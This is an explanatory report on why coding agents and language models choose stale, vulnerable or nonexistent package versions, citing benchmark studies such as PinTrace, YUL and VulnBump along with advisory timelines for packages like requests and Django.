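# Stale training knowledge and unsafe package choices by coding agents

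## What must an agent know to choose a software package, and how does that knowledge go out of date?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It edits files, runs commands, reads the results, and repeats until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. The program that runs this loop is called the harness. It also carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests to do things like open a file or run a command. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and OpenCode are both coding agents. Some harnesses also support hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, such as just before a command. A hook can block the command regardless of the model's output.

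Almost all software reuses code that other people wrote and published as packages. Developers used to pick those packages and their versions by hand. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who accepts code from a model also accepts the model's choice of version, often without noticing. The model learned about packages from training text that stops at some date, but packages keep changing. An agent that works from memory may therefore ask for an old version, call a function that no longer exists, or install a release with a published security flaw, and it may also name a package that never existed.

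### From request to working code

A user with a Python project might make a small request, such as "add a web client to this project". A web client is code that fetches pages or data from other computers.

An agent must first know a package's exact name. Python packages live in a public registry called PyPI, from which anyone can download them, and JavaScript has a similar one called npm. PyPI alone holds over 600,000 packages, by Wang and colleagues' count. Common Python choices for a web client are requests, httpx and aiohttp. The agent should also know which projects are still maintained. For years the obvious JavaScript choice was a package called request, but its maintainers deprecated it in February 2020, meaning that they advised people to stop using it. Deprecation is only a warning, so old projects can still install the package, and so can an agent that doesn't know it was deprecated.

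The agent must also choose a version. Many projects use semantic versioning, which gives each release a three-part number. In requests 2.31.0, the major number is 2, the minor number is 31 and the patch number is 0. Maintainers raise the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for an addition that leaves existing code working, and the major number when existing code may break. Nothing enforces this convention, and minor releases sometimes break existing code. The agent also needs to know whether the version is still maintained. After a version's end-of-life date, maintainers issue no more fixes, even for security. Python 3.9 passed that date in October 2025.

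An agent must also know whether a package version has known security flaws. A disclosed flaw usually has a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Advisory databases, such as GitHub's, link each flaw to the packages and versions it affects and normally list the first release with a fix. A program can query them in seconds. The package itself doesn't contain this information, so an agent could read every line of requests 2.31.0 without learning whether an advisory applies to it.

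The agent records its choice in the manifest, the project file that lists the packages a project needs and the versions it accepts. In Python this is often a file called requirements.txt. An entry can be a pin, such as requests==2.31.0, which accepts exactly one version, or a range, such as requests>=2.31.0. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a study of coding agents' package choices, uses this pair to define staleness. If the registry's latest stable release is 2.34.2, the pin is stale, but the range is not, because it accepts 2.34.2. A range can also be stale if it excludes the latest release, as pandas<3 excludes pandas 3.0.6. An agent doesn't need to remember any versions if it leaves the number out. For example, the command "npm install react" fetches the latest release of React, a JavaScript package for building web pages.

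A package manager, which for Python is usually pip, installs the packages the agent chose and any others they need. The requests package, for example, needs four others, including urllib3, which handles the connections. Packages that a project needs only because its other packages need them are called transitive dependencies. The package manager's resolver searches for a set of versions that satisfies the version ranges set by the project and all its packages. Many projects record the exact set in a lockfile so that the next installation repeats it. The manifest alone therefore does not determine what gets installed. Sharma and colleagues note that a resolver can install an older release from an open range if a lockfile holds the older one, or if the local tools are too old for the newest.

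A bad choice can also do damage during installation. An npm package can include scripts that the package manager runs at this stage, where the settings allow it, and a Python package that arrives as source code can run its own build script. These scripts have the agent's permissions, so they can read whatever the agent can read, which on a developer's machine may include passwords and access keys. They can then send that data wherever the network allows. This can happen even if the agent never calls a function from the package, and reviewing the finished code comes too late to prevent it.

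To write code that uses the package, the agent has to know its interface, which includes the names of its functions and the options they take. Suppose the web client should try again when a connection fails. The usual way to do this with requests uses part of urllib3, which had an option called method_whitelist. In 2020 the maintainers renamed the option allowed_methods and deprecated the old name, which still worked until version 2.0 removed it in 2023. Code copied from an older tutorial therefore runs with urllib3 1.26 but fails with an error under 2.0, so whether the agent's code works depends on the version of a package it never chose.

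The tests run last. They would catch the missing option if they exercised that line, but they would probably not catch a security flaw. Wang and colleagues describe a model that attached cryptography 41.0.3, a release of a Python encryption package, to correct, working code. The release exists and installs without an error, but seven known CVEs apply to it. None of the steps so far would detect these vulnerabilities unless someone had added a security check.

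### Which facts age

The `requests` package is used to fetch things from the web, as it was ten years ago. Other facts about it go out of date more quickly.

The latest version number goes out of date fastest, since every release replaces it, but much of the time this does little harm. Advisories are a harder problem, because a new one can reveal a flaw in a version that was previously considered safe. The maintainers released requests 2.31.0 in May 2023 to fix a flaw that could leak proxy passwords, and recommending it that summer was good security advice. A year later, a new advisory, CVE-2024-35195, covered every release before 2.32.0. In those releases, once a program had opened a connection to a host without checking its certificate, later connections to the same host could skip the check too. Articles from 2023 that recommend 2.31.0 are still on the web, and a model may have learned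 from them.

Interfaces change more slowly, often with years of warning, as with method_whitelist. Package names last longest, and an agent is perhaps least likely to doubt them, but they change too. The maintainers of PyPDF2, a Python package for reading PDF files, continued their work under the name pypdf. The last release under the old name dates from 2022 and still installs. Packages can also be deleted. In March 2016, left-pad, a few lines of JavaScript that pad text, was removed from npm by its author, and builds failed at companies that didn't know they depended on it. A registry may let someone else register a deleted name, and a model that learned the name as safe would then direct users to a stranger's code.

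### How old a model's knowledge is

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, but the cutoff is not sharp. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for one of its models, distinguishes the end of the training data from the "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For the older Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic puts the end of the training data at August 2025 and the reliable cutoff at May 2025. Such a gap is unsurprising because people keep writing about a release for years, and little of that text exists yet for releases made just before the cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may end at January 2025. It doesn't name the domains, so a developer cannot tell which date applies to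 software packages.

A model goes through some months of further training and testing between its cutoff and its release, and its knowledge keeps aging while it is in service. Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, has a cutoff of June 2026 (Anthropic, *Models overview*), was released in September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and is scheduled for retirement no earlier than 22 September 2027 (Anthropic, *Model deprecations*). Its knowledge was about three months old at release and will be at least fifteen months old when it is retired.

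OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. OpenAI released the model to a first group of customers on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for its cloud customers, lists the model's end of life there as no earlier than 8 September 2027. The model's most recent knowledge was therefore four months old at launch and will be at least sixteen months old when AWS retires it.

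Older models can stay in service for a long time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support periods, the model came out on 14 April 2025 and OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027. An agent using it just before the shutdown would have knowledge more than 31 months old.

### Why an agent gets it wrong

The ten models that Wang and colleagues studied picked versions that were already 9 to 31 months old at each model's cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't explain every outdated choice. At least three different things can go wrong, and they need different remedies.

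Some facts are newer than a model's training data. An advisory published in August 2026 came too late for GPT-6 Astra's training text, though a later model's would include it. However well GPT-6 Astra reasons, it cannot recall the advisory, and has to look it up or read it in text that a person or program supplies.

Other facts were public before the cutoff, but older text outweighs them. A version that was standard for two years appears in a great many manifests, tutorials and forum answers, while the advisory against it appears in far fewer places. A language model continues text in ways that its training made probable, so after "requests==" it is more likely to write the old version number, even if it could describe the advisory when asked directly. Evidence from Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. Depending on the model, in 72% to 91% of the cases where the chosen version had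 a known CVE, the CVE had been disclosed before that model's cutoff, and all ten models tended towards the same few risky releases. This rules out the cutoff date as the main explanation, but it does not quite prove the mechanism, since a public advisory may still be missing from a training set. A later cutoff would help less than one might expect, because the old text would still be in the training data.

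Models also invent package names and version numbers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of numpyfast, which sounds like a faster version of the numerical package NumPy but does not exist on PyPI. Wang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations, made with the help of language models, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions were hallucinations. Unlike an outdated name, an invented one may never have existed, so there is no missing fact for fresher data to supply. Attackers can also register names that models tend to invent, which is called slopsquatting.

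Problems with different causes can look alike. An installation may fail because the model made up the package name, or because the author deleted the package after the model learned of it. A model may pin an old version because it doesn't know about the new release, or because it still follows older text in its training data. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the date of the release or deletion with the model's training cutoff and, for missing packages, checking the registry's history. Some old pins are not mistakes. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, agents chose old releases of the programming language Kotlin because the project had to run on Java 7.

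### Stale, vulnerable, incompatible, malicious

People often use "outdated" and "unsafe" as if they meant the same thing. Four words keep the faults separate.

| Term | Meaning | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The declared version or range does not admit the package's latest stable release | The registry |
| Vulnerable | At least one published security advisory applies to the release | An advisory database |
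| Incompatible | The release will not install alongside the project's other software, or does not fit the code that calls it | Installing it and running the code |
| Malicious | Someone put harmful code into the package on purpose | Malware reports and inspection of the code |

A package version can be stale even if it has no known vulnerabilities. When NumPy 2.0.0 came out in June 2024, every project that pinned NumPy 1.26.4 was left with a stale version, although no advisory applied to it. Many of these projects had good reason to delay upgrading, because the new major version was incompatible with their existing code.

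The latest version of a package can also be vulnerable. In January 2024 an advisory, CVE-2024-23342, reported that the Python package ecdsa, which makes digital signatures, could leak a private key to an attacker who measured how long signing took. The flaw affected the newest release as well as older ones, and the maintainers planned no fix because they considered such attacks outside the project's scope. An agent that checked only for the latest version would have missed the flaw.

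Whether a release is considered vulnerable also depends on what people have found and published so far. A release with no advisory may have a flaw that nobody has noticed, and few people may be looking for flaws in a package past its end of life.

Unlike a flaw, malicious code can act on installation and doesn't need an attacker to exploit a mistake later. It is also not especially likely to be in old releases. In early 2024, a person who had spent years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, which makes widely used compression software, secretly added a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Those were the newest releases at the time, and users who had stayed on 5.4 did not have the backdoor.

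## Which versions do models choose from memory alone?

A model that cannot query a registry has to take every version number from its training. Wang and colleagues tested ten models without tools on PinTrace, a benchmark that records the versions models attach to Python code. The newest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so the test did not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

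### How PinTrace works

The benchmark's 1,000 tasks are real Stack Overflow questions posted between January 2020 and January 2026, about three quarters of them from 2020 to 2022. Each has an accepted answer with valid Python code that imports at least one third-party package. The researchers sampled the questions to give less common packages a fair chance of inclusion. The tasks cover 267 packages, though pandas (142 tasks), NumPy (123) and Django (88) appear most often.

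Wang and colleagues included a package in their benchmark only if OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a public database of security advisories, listed at least one CVE for it. They wanted every task to be able to reveal a security problem. Because this rule excluded packages with no listed CVEs, the vulnerability rates in all their security results are probably higher than the rates for Python packages in general.

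Each model answered every question under two prompts. The first asked for a version in a comment beside each import, such as `import requests # version==2.31.0`. The second asked for a requirements.txt file with a version for each package, where the model could write a range instead of an exact version. The researchers collected one answer per prompt, so they could not measure how much a model's choices vary between attempts.

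A program then extracted the versions, checked whether they existed on PyPI, and looked up their CVEs in a February 2026 copy of OSV. The researchers also tested whether the packages would install and work with the code.

GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of the packages it used when the prompt asked for versions in comments, but for only 6% when the prompt asked for them in a requirements file. In the file, it mostly wrote bare package names. The results below on the age and existence of versions therefore come from the comments, which contain much more evidence of what models remember.

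### Old releases, and few of them

Version lag is the time between the release of the version a model chooses and the model's knowledge cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the longest median lag, at 31 months. It also had the latest stated cutoff, January 2026, but its median version came out in June 2023. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the shortest median lag, at 9 months, with a stated cutoff of April 2024 and a median version from July 2023. GPT-5.4's median lag was about 16 months.

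These two models' cutoffs are 21 months apart, but the versions they chose are almost equally old. Two older Qwen models, both with December 2024 cutoffs, chose versions with median release dates of March and May 2023. The differences in lag among these four models therefore come almost entirely from their cutoffs. GPT-5.4 chose newer releases, with a median date of around April 2024.

The cutoffs are also less certain than the release dates. For six of the ten models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, Wang and colleagues found no official date and asked the model itself, which can easily be wrong. Qwen3.5-397B came out on 15 February 2026, so the cutoff it gave would leave about a month for the training and testing that normally follow a cutoff. If its data ended in mid-2025, its lag would be about 24 months, which is still long but not exceptional.

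The old questions might also have influenced the results, since a question from 2020 may include code written for the packages of that time. This cannot fully explain the results, because the typical chosen version is from 2023 or later and most of the questions are older.

The models also strongly tended to choose the same version of a package. Across all ten models, 75% of the versions given for the requests package were 2.31.0, although it has more than 50 published releases. For djangorestframework, which programmers use to build web interfaces for other programs, 73% were 3.14.0. The most common NumPy version, 1.24.3, had a 43% share, as did Django 4.2.0. If one of these releases has a security flaw, models will repeat it in many unrelated projects.

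### The case of requests 2.31.0

For a year after its release in May 2023, requests 2.31.0 remained the newest version, and nobody published an advisory against it.

The first advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56* (2024), appeared on 20 May 2024 and covered the certificate-checking flaw described earlier. Version 2.32.0 included the fix, but Safety (2024), a service that tracks vulnerable Python packages, notes that 2.32.0 and 2.32.1 were both yanked because of conflicts with the fix. Yanking withdraws a release without deleting it, so pip skips it unless a project pins that exact version.

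A second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7* (2025), followed on 9 June 2025. A specially written web address could make `requests` send a user's saved login details to the wrong site. The third, OSV's *CVE-2026-25645* (2026), concerns only programs that call `extract_zipped_paths()` directly.

The table sets these dates beside the stated cutoffs of two PinTrace models.

| Date | Event | Advisories against 2.31.0 |
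|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | requests 2.31.0 comes out | 0 |
| April 2024 | Kimi K2.5's stated cutoff | 0 |
| 20 May 2024 | First advisory, fixed in 2.32.0 | 1 |
| 9 June 2025 | Second advisory, fixed in 2.32.4 | 2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5.4's cutoff | 2 |
| February 2026 | PinTrace's copy of OSV | 2 |
| 25 March 2026 | Third advisory, fixed in 2.33.0 | 3 |

If Kimi K2.5's training data really ended in April 2024, 2.31.0 was the newest release it could have known, and no advisory applied to that release yet. A model with that cutoff would have needed newer information to choose better. By GPT-5.4's cutoff, the first advisory had been public for about fifteen months and the second for about two, so a model with that cutoff could have learned, at least from the first, that 2.31.0 was unsafe. A model may therefore choose 2.31.0 either because it lacks knowledge of the advisories or because that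 knowledge was outweighed.

The example also shows a problem with version lag as a measure. With an April 2024 cutoff, 2.31.0 has a lag of eleven months even though it was the latest release at the time. Packages with infrequent releases will produce a lag even when a model's knowledge is perfect. The median lags in PinTrace therefore do not measure how many releases behind the models were, and some of the old versions they chose may have been the newest available at the cutoff.

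### Why old versions win

Wang and colleagues say the lag occurs because more text mentions older releases, which leads models to choose them.

Several results fit this explanation. Models from different companies favored the same releases, so one company's mistake could not explain the pattern. Two Qwen3 models with the same cutoff chose versions of similar age, although one uses about seven times as many parameters to process each word. Models with later cutoffs also did not choose proportionally newer versions. But models might agree for another reason, for example because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. A version that older models favor could then spread to newer ones, regardless of how common it is in human-written code.

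The hypothesis assumes that old versions are more common in the text models are trained on. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 requirements.txt files from public GitHub projects and found that a large share of the pinned versions were well behind the latest release. For NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, the packages it studied most closely, developers' pins covered nearly the whole release history, and many were several years old. So the assumption looks right for manifests, although they are only a small part of a model's training text.

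The same files are some evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, which is that models reproduce the version frequencies in their training data. Real projects use a wide spread of versions, but three quarters of the models' answers for the `requests` package named a single release. Perhaps training strengthens whichever answer is already most common. The comparison is loose because the two studies did not analyze the same packages in the same way.

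Cipollone and colleagues also found that models knew the interfaces of newer package versions less well, and that nearness to the knowledge cutoff did not explain the decline. This fits the frequency hypothesis, but they either told the models which version to use or left the version out, and never asked them to choose one. *VersiCode* (2024), an earlier benchmark of code for specific package versions, suggests two likely causes of a similar decline but does not test them. Most of the training data is older code, and examples written for older versions keep accumulating because new releases usually keep old functions working.

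In the closest thing to a direct test, *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well each language model predicted each month's text, and took the month it predicted best as the model's effective cutoff. They then searched the models' public training data for near copies of the articles and matched each copy to the month it most resembled.

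Models trained on a dataset called the Pile best predicted the March 2020 versions of Wikipedia pages. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from that month, repeated three times, and the number of near copies also peaked for that month. The RedPajama models best predicted the 2019 versions, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. This happened because text collected from the rest of the web contained many older copies, including old pages that later collections had picked up again. Larger models had the same effective cutoff as smaller ones trained on the same data.

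This is good evidence that repeated old text can outweigh a newer version that is also in the training data. But Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predict whole passages, and a version number is only a few characters long. They also compared existing models without changing the number of copies, so another difference in the data could have contributed.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, studied a task closer to choosing a version. They wrote 20,148 questions whose correct answers had changed at least several times since 2000. The answers from Llama 2, a Meta model with a training cutoff of September 2022, best matched those that were correct in 2019. The researchers then trained it further on questions paired with their 2022 answers, picking examples it already had some chance of answering correctly. Its score on the 2022 answers to other questions rose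 by up to 62%. The model apparently already had much of the newer knowledge but gave older answers by default. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training data covered recent years less well, but they left testing this to future work.

To test the frequency hypothesis directly for packages, researchers could take a model whose training data is public and compare how often each release of a package appears in the data with how often the model writes it. A stronger test would train two models on data that differs only in how often each release appears. Apparently nobody has published either test, so the hypothesis remains the best-supported explanation for why models choose old versions, but it is not established.

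### Version numbers that do not exist

Frequency cannot explain every bad choice, because some of the versions that models write do not exist. In PinTrace, 2,998 of 26,691 package uses (11.23%) did not match an available release on PyPI. In 241 of these cases, the package name was wrong. Models often used the name that appears in Python code, such as scikit_learn, instead of the PyPI name, scikit-learn.

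Wang and colleagues classify the other 2,757 as invented version numbers. Some are very close to real ones. For example, three models repeatedly chose version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, an image-processing package, but the real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. A few may also be real releases that maintainers later yanked, which the study also counted as invalid.

The 11.23% probably understates how often a written version is wrong, because its denominator includes packages for which the model gave no version. The rates reported for each model imply that the models wrote about 20,000 versions in total, so roughly 14% of those would be invented.

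Some of the versions that models guess do exist. Six models gave NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, after all six stated cutoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models continued the pattern of earlier version numbers. This must be true of at least one model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has a cutoff of August 2024 and was released on 5 April 2025, before NumPy 2.2.5. Llama 4 Scout must be among the six because only six of the ten models have cutoffs early enough. For some of the others, the stated cutoff may be wrong. Kimi K2.5, whose cutoff is the model's own estimate, wrote 95 versions newer than that date, more than any other model.

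The software security company Sonatype reports a higher rate of invented versions in a different task. For *From Guesswork to Grounded*, it asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for packages in real business applications. The packages came from four registries: PyPI, npm, Maven Central for Java, and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. GPT-5 recommended nonexistent versions 10,235 times, which is the 27.76% figure mentioned earlier. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a service that supplies AI agents with current package data.

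Sonatype's results may differ from PinTrace's partly because of the task. Asking a model for an upgrade steers it towards the newest releases, which appear least in its training data, whereas PinTrace let it name any version it remembered. Sonatype also tested packages from three registries that PinTrace did not cover.

When GPT-5 reported high confidence, 1.7% of its recommendations named a nonexistent version, compared with 19.2% at medium confidence and 47.4% at low confidence. But it reported high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases, so a developer who accepted only those recommendations would have received very few. Sonatype calls the high-confidence recommendations 98% accurate, which means only that the versions existed, and they could still have been vulnerable or incompatible.

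In a later announcement, Sonatype reported that the best newer models without live data still invented about one in sixteen recommendations. That is a large improvement, but newer models also recommended "no change" more often. Those recommendations can't include an invented version number because they don't name a new version, so some of the improvement may come from caution rather than better knowledge.

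### How much of the exposure comes from memory?

PinTrace's most prominent result is that 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one package version with a known CVE. To see what this means, it helps to look at how Wang and colleagues calculated their two main security rates:

- **Library vulnerability rate:** the number of package uses whose version has at least one CVE, divided by the number whose version exists on PyPI.
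- **Task exposure:** the number of tasks with at least one such vulnerable package use, divided by all 1,000 tasks.

GPT-5.4, for example, had a library vulnerability rate of 40.5% and a task exposure of 46.2% when it wrote versions in comments. Depending on the model, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical, though that rating doesn't mean an attacker could exploit the flaw in a particular program.

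Both rates include versions that the models didn't specify. When a model gave no version, the researchers used the package's latest release on PyPI as of February 2026. They still describe the result as the risk of versions that models specify.

The problem is easiest to see in the study's list of the most common vulnerable choices. Django 6.0.1 is at the top, and the study reports that all ten models specified it, 400 times in total. Django released that version on 6 January 2026 (Django, 2026). GPT-5.4's knowledge ends in August 2025, and only Qwen3.5-397B has a stated cutoff as late as January 2026. The study also reports that GPT-5.4 wrote no version released after its cutoff. The models probably left out the version, and the researchers' program filled in 6.0.1.

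Version 6.0.1 is misleading even as a stand-in for the latest release. Django's (2026) notes for 6.0.2, dated 3 February, list six security fixes. A program that treated 6.0.1 as the latest version must have used a release list from before that update, yet the researchers' copy of the advisories was recent enough to include flaws in 6.0.1.

Version 3.1.2 of Flask, another Python package for building websites, is also among the most common vulnerable choices. OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026), which covers 3.1.2 and all earlier versions, dates from 21 February, so the advisory list seems to be more than two weeks newer than the release list. A developer who installed Django on the advisory list's date without specifying a version would normally have received 6.0.2, which doesn't have the flaws counted against 6.0.1.

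How much this affects a model's result depends on how often the model gave a version. For each prompt, the table shows the share of package uses where the model gave a version, and the resulting task exposure. An asterisk marks a cutoff that the researchers got by asking the model.

| Model | Cutoff | Version given in comments | Tasks exposed | Version given in requirements file | Tasks exposed |
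|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 95% | 46.2% | 6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 88% | 50.5% | 15% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jan 2025 | 91% | 50.7% | 8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | May 2025* | 70% | 54.0% | 51% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Apr 2024* | 72% | 55.7% | 46% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Jan 2026* | 94% | 50.4% | 40% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Dec 2024* | 62% | 51.7% | 43% | 36.9% |
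| Qwen3-30B | Dec 2024* | 27% | 36.7% | 59% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Jun 2024* | 91% | 52.1% | 19% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | 58% | 51.7% | 8% | 21.8% |

The lowest figure in the headline range, 36.7%, is for Qwen3-30B, which gave versions for only about a quarter of its package uses. The researchers' program supplied the rest, so this figure is a poor measure of the model's memory. The highest, 55.7%, is for Kimi K2.5, which used about 3.5 packages per task, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.4. Using more packages makes a task more likely to count as exposed, even if the model's memory is no worse.

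GPT-5.4 offers the clearest comparison because it gave a version almost every time under one prompt and almost never under the other. In comments, it left out the version for only about 115 of 2,387 package uses. Of all these uses, 827 were vulnerable, so at least 86% of the vulnerable uses must have had a version that GPT-5.4 recalled.

But some of this exposure would have remained if GPT-5.4 had written no versions. When it wrote requirements files, the program filled in the latest release for 94% of package uses, and 28.1% of tasks were still exposed. So recalled versions added about 18 percentage points, or two fifths of the 46.2%.

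That is probably an underestimate. The mismatch between the two lists made unversioned packages look more dangerous than they were. Django and Flask alone, which appear in 88 and 61 of the tasks, could account for around half of the 281 exposed tasks in GPT-5.4's requirements files. GPT-5.4 also used more packages under that prompt, which gave each task more chances to be exposed.

In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the safest known version of each package, and its exposure fell to 10.9%, 35 percentage points below the result from memory. The difference was about 18 points when they compared memory with an imperfect version of "install the latest". These figures apply to packages with a history of CVEs, and a project that uses other packages may benefit much less from either alternative.

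The difference between the two prompts does not always isolate the effect of memory, because the models named different packages and some wrote version ranges instead of pinning exact versions. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, gave versions for half of the packages in its requirements files, yet fewer of its tasks were exposed than GPT-5.4's.

The earlier finding on disclosure dates holds up better. Overall, 82% of the CVEs were public before the model's cutoff, ranging from 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91% for Qwen3.5-397B. Part of that range arises because a later cutoff leaves more time for disclosure, and Qwen3.5-397B's cutoff is uncertain. The count includes each CVE once per model, however often the model chose an affected version. The filled-in Django and Flask releases cannot have inflated the share, because their February 2026 advisories came after every model's cutoff. If the count includes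 those advisories, the true share for versions that models recalled is higher.

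## Do agents that can look up versions still choose old ones?

The models in PinTrace had to work from memory, but a coding agent can usually query a registry, so it may not need to remember version numbers. In a November 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They mainly evaluated a guard that blocks stale versions, but they also ran every task without it, which shows what versions the agents choose on their own.

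### Sixty tasks without a guard

The tasks cover six package ecosystems, meaning registries and their tools. The researchers took the ten most-downloaded packages in each ecosystem and had a coding agent write a one-line request suited to each. One request was for a new Python project that does heavy array and matrix calculations, a natural job for NumPy. The requests never mentioned a package or a manifest, so the agent doing the task had to decide whether to use a package and which version to declare.

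Each agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 180 runs per agent. Opus declared no package in 34 of its runs, which left 146 valid runs. DeepSeek declared none in 40 and ran out of time in one more, which left 139. A run counted as stale if the agent's entry for the target package excluded the latest release as of 2 October 2026. Opus had 42 stale runs (29%) and DeepSeek had 54 (39%).

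| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |
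| All except GitHub Actions and Maven | 6 of 86 (7%) | 5 of 79 (6%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of ecosystems. GitHub Actions supplied a sixth of the tasks but 71% of Opus's stale runs and 56% of DeepSeek's. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Without Maven as well, the two agents' rates are about equal, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from Java projects.

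The zeros for npm rest on little evidence, because the agents declared the target package in only about three of the ten tasks each time. Opus had exactly 14 stale runs in each of the three rounds, which suggests that the same tasks produced stale versions every time. The sample is therefore closer to 60 independent observations per agent than to 180.

### Fetching a version or typing one

The agents did well in Python mostly without having to remember version numbers, so the result is not evidence that these models remember them well. The models in PinTrace tended to recall old versions. These agents usually ran `uv add`, a command of the Python package manager uv, which needs only the package's name, looks up the latest release on PyPI and writes it into the manifest. The commands `go get`, `cargo add` and `npm install` can do the same for Go, Rust and JavaScript. In a few Python runs,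 the agents typed an open range with `>=`, which also accepts the latest release.

Sharma and colleagues credit the models' training for this habit. It stays useful much longer than a version number does, since the command for fetching the newest release can stay the same for years. But nothing enforces it, and in the stale Cargo runs the agents typed a version into the manifest when they could have run `cargo add`.

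GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and other routine jobs automatically, has no command of this kind. A workflow file lists the reusable steps, called actions, with a tag for each. Both agents wrote these tags from memory without looking any up. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release of that action was v7.0.1. Maintainers can move a floating tag like v4 to each new version 4 release, so a workflow that uses it can still receive version 4 fixes and is less outdated than one pinned to an early 4.0 release. However, it cannot receive anything from versions 5, 6 or 7.

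The agents could reach online registries. In 24 of the 30 Maven runs, Opus fetched the official list of releases from Maven Central, the main Java registry, before writing the manifest. DeepSeek queried the registry in only 14 of its 30 runs, mostly to find the version of Spring Boot, a framework for building Java services. DeepSeek wrote the versions of other libraries from memory. In all three runs of one task, it declared version 5.11.4 of junit-jupiter, a testing package, when the latest was 6.1.3.

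Access to a registry therefore helps only if the agent uses it. The results do not show whether the model or the harness accounts for the difference in Maven, because Opus and DeepSeek ran in different harnesses with different built-in instructions. The researchers did not test either model in the other's harness.

### Lookups that still end in an old version

An agent can look up a version and still get an old answer. DeepSeek twice queried the search service at search.maven.org, whose index was out of date. The index listed Spring Boot 3.5.3 and version 1.18.38 of Lombok, another Java package, as the newest releases. In both cases the error came from the index rather than the model's memory, so the remedy would be a better source.

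An agent may also find the right version and reject it. In one run, DeepSeek saw that the latest release of mysql-connector-j, which connects Java programs to MySQL databases, was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme. It chose 9.7.0 instead, "for predictability". In the runs with the guard, it also expressed suspicion of some correct new versions.

Some old choices were sensible. Both agents pinned version 0.24 of a package of Go programming tools because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. They also chose old Kotlin releases in most runs of the task that required Java 7. DeepSeek found its release by building the project with one older Kotlin release after another until one worked.

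These deliberate pins could explain a good part of the stale runs outside GitHub Actions. Both agents had one stale Go run in each round, which fits a single task with a deliberate pin. If such a task explains the Go runs, and the Kotlin task explains up to three of Opus's six stale Maven runs, then up to half of Opus's 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions were reasonable decisions.

The count also misses some stale versions because it covers only each task's target package. In one DeepSeek run, the guard rejected three actions besides the one the researchers were counting.

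### Finding a safe version is harder

An agent can look up the latest release number with one command. But to remove a known vulnerability, it needs to find out which releases contain the fix and whether any other advisory applies to them.

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 upgrade tasks in 43 real projects. All but one of its authors are affiliated only with Snyk, which sells vulnerability scanners. In one condition, the researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, the name of a vulnerable package and a list of its vulnerabilities, and told it to upgrade the package. The agent could search the web and query package registries, but it had no scanner and wasn't told which version to choose. The researchers scanned the project again after each attempt.

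In 64 of the 307 tasks (21%), the agent upgraded to a version that was still vulnerable. The number fell to 13 in a second condition, where the researchers gave the agent Snyk's recommended version and let it run the scanner. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been missing information, even though the agent could search the web.

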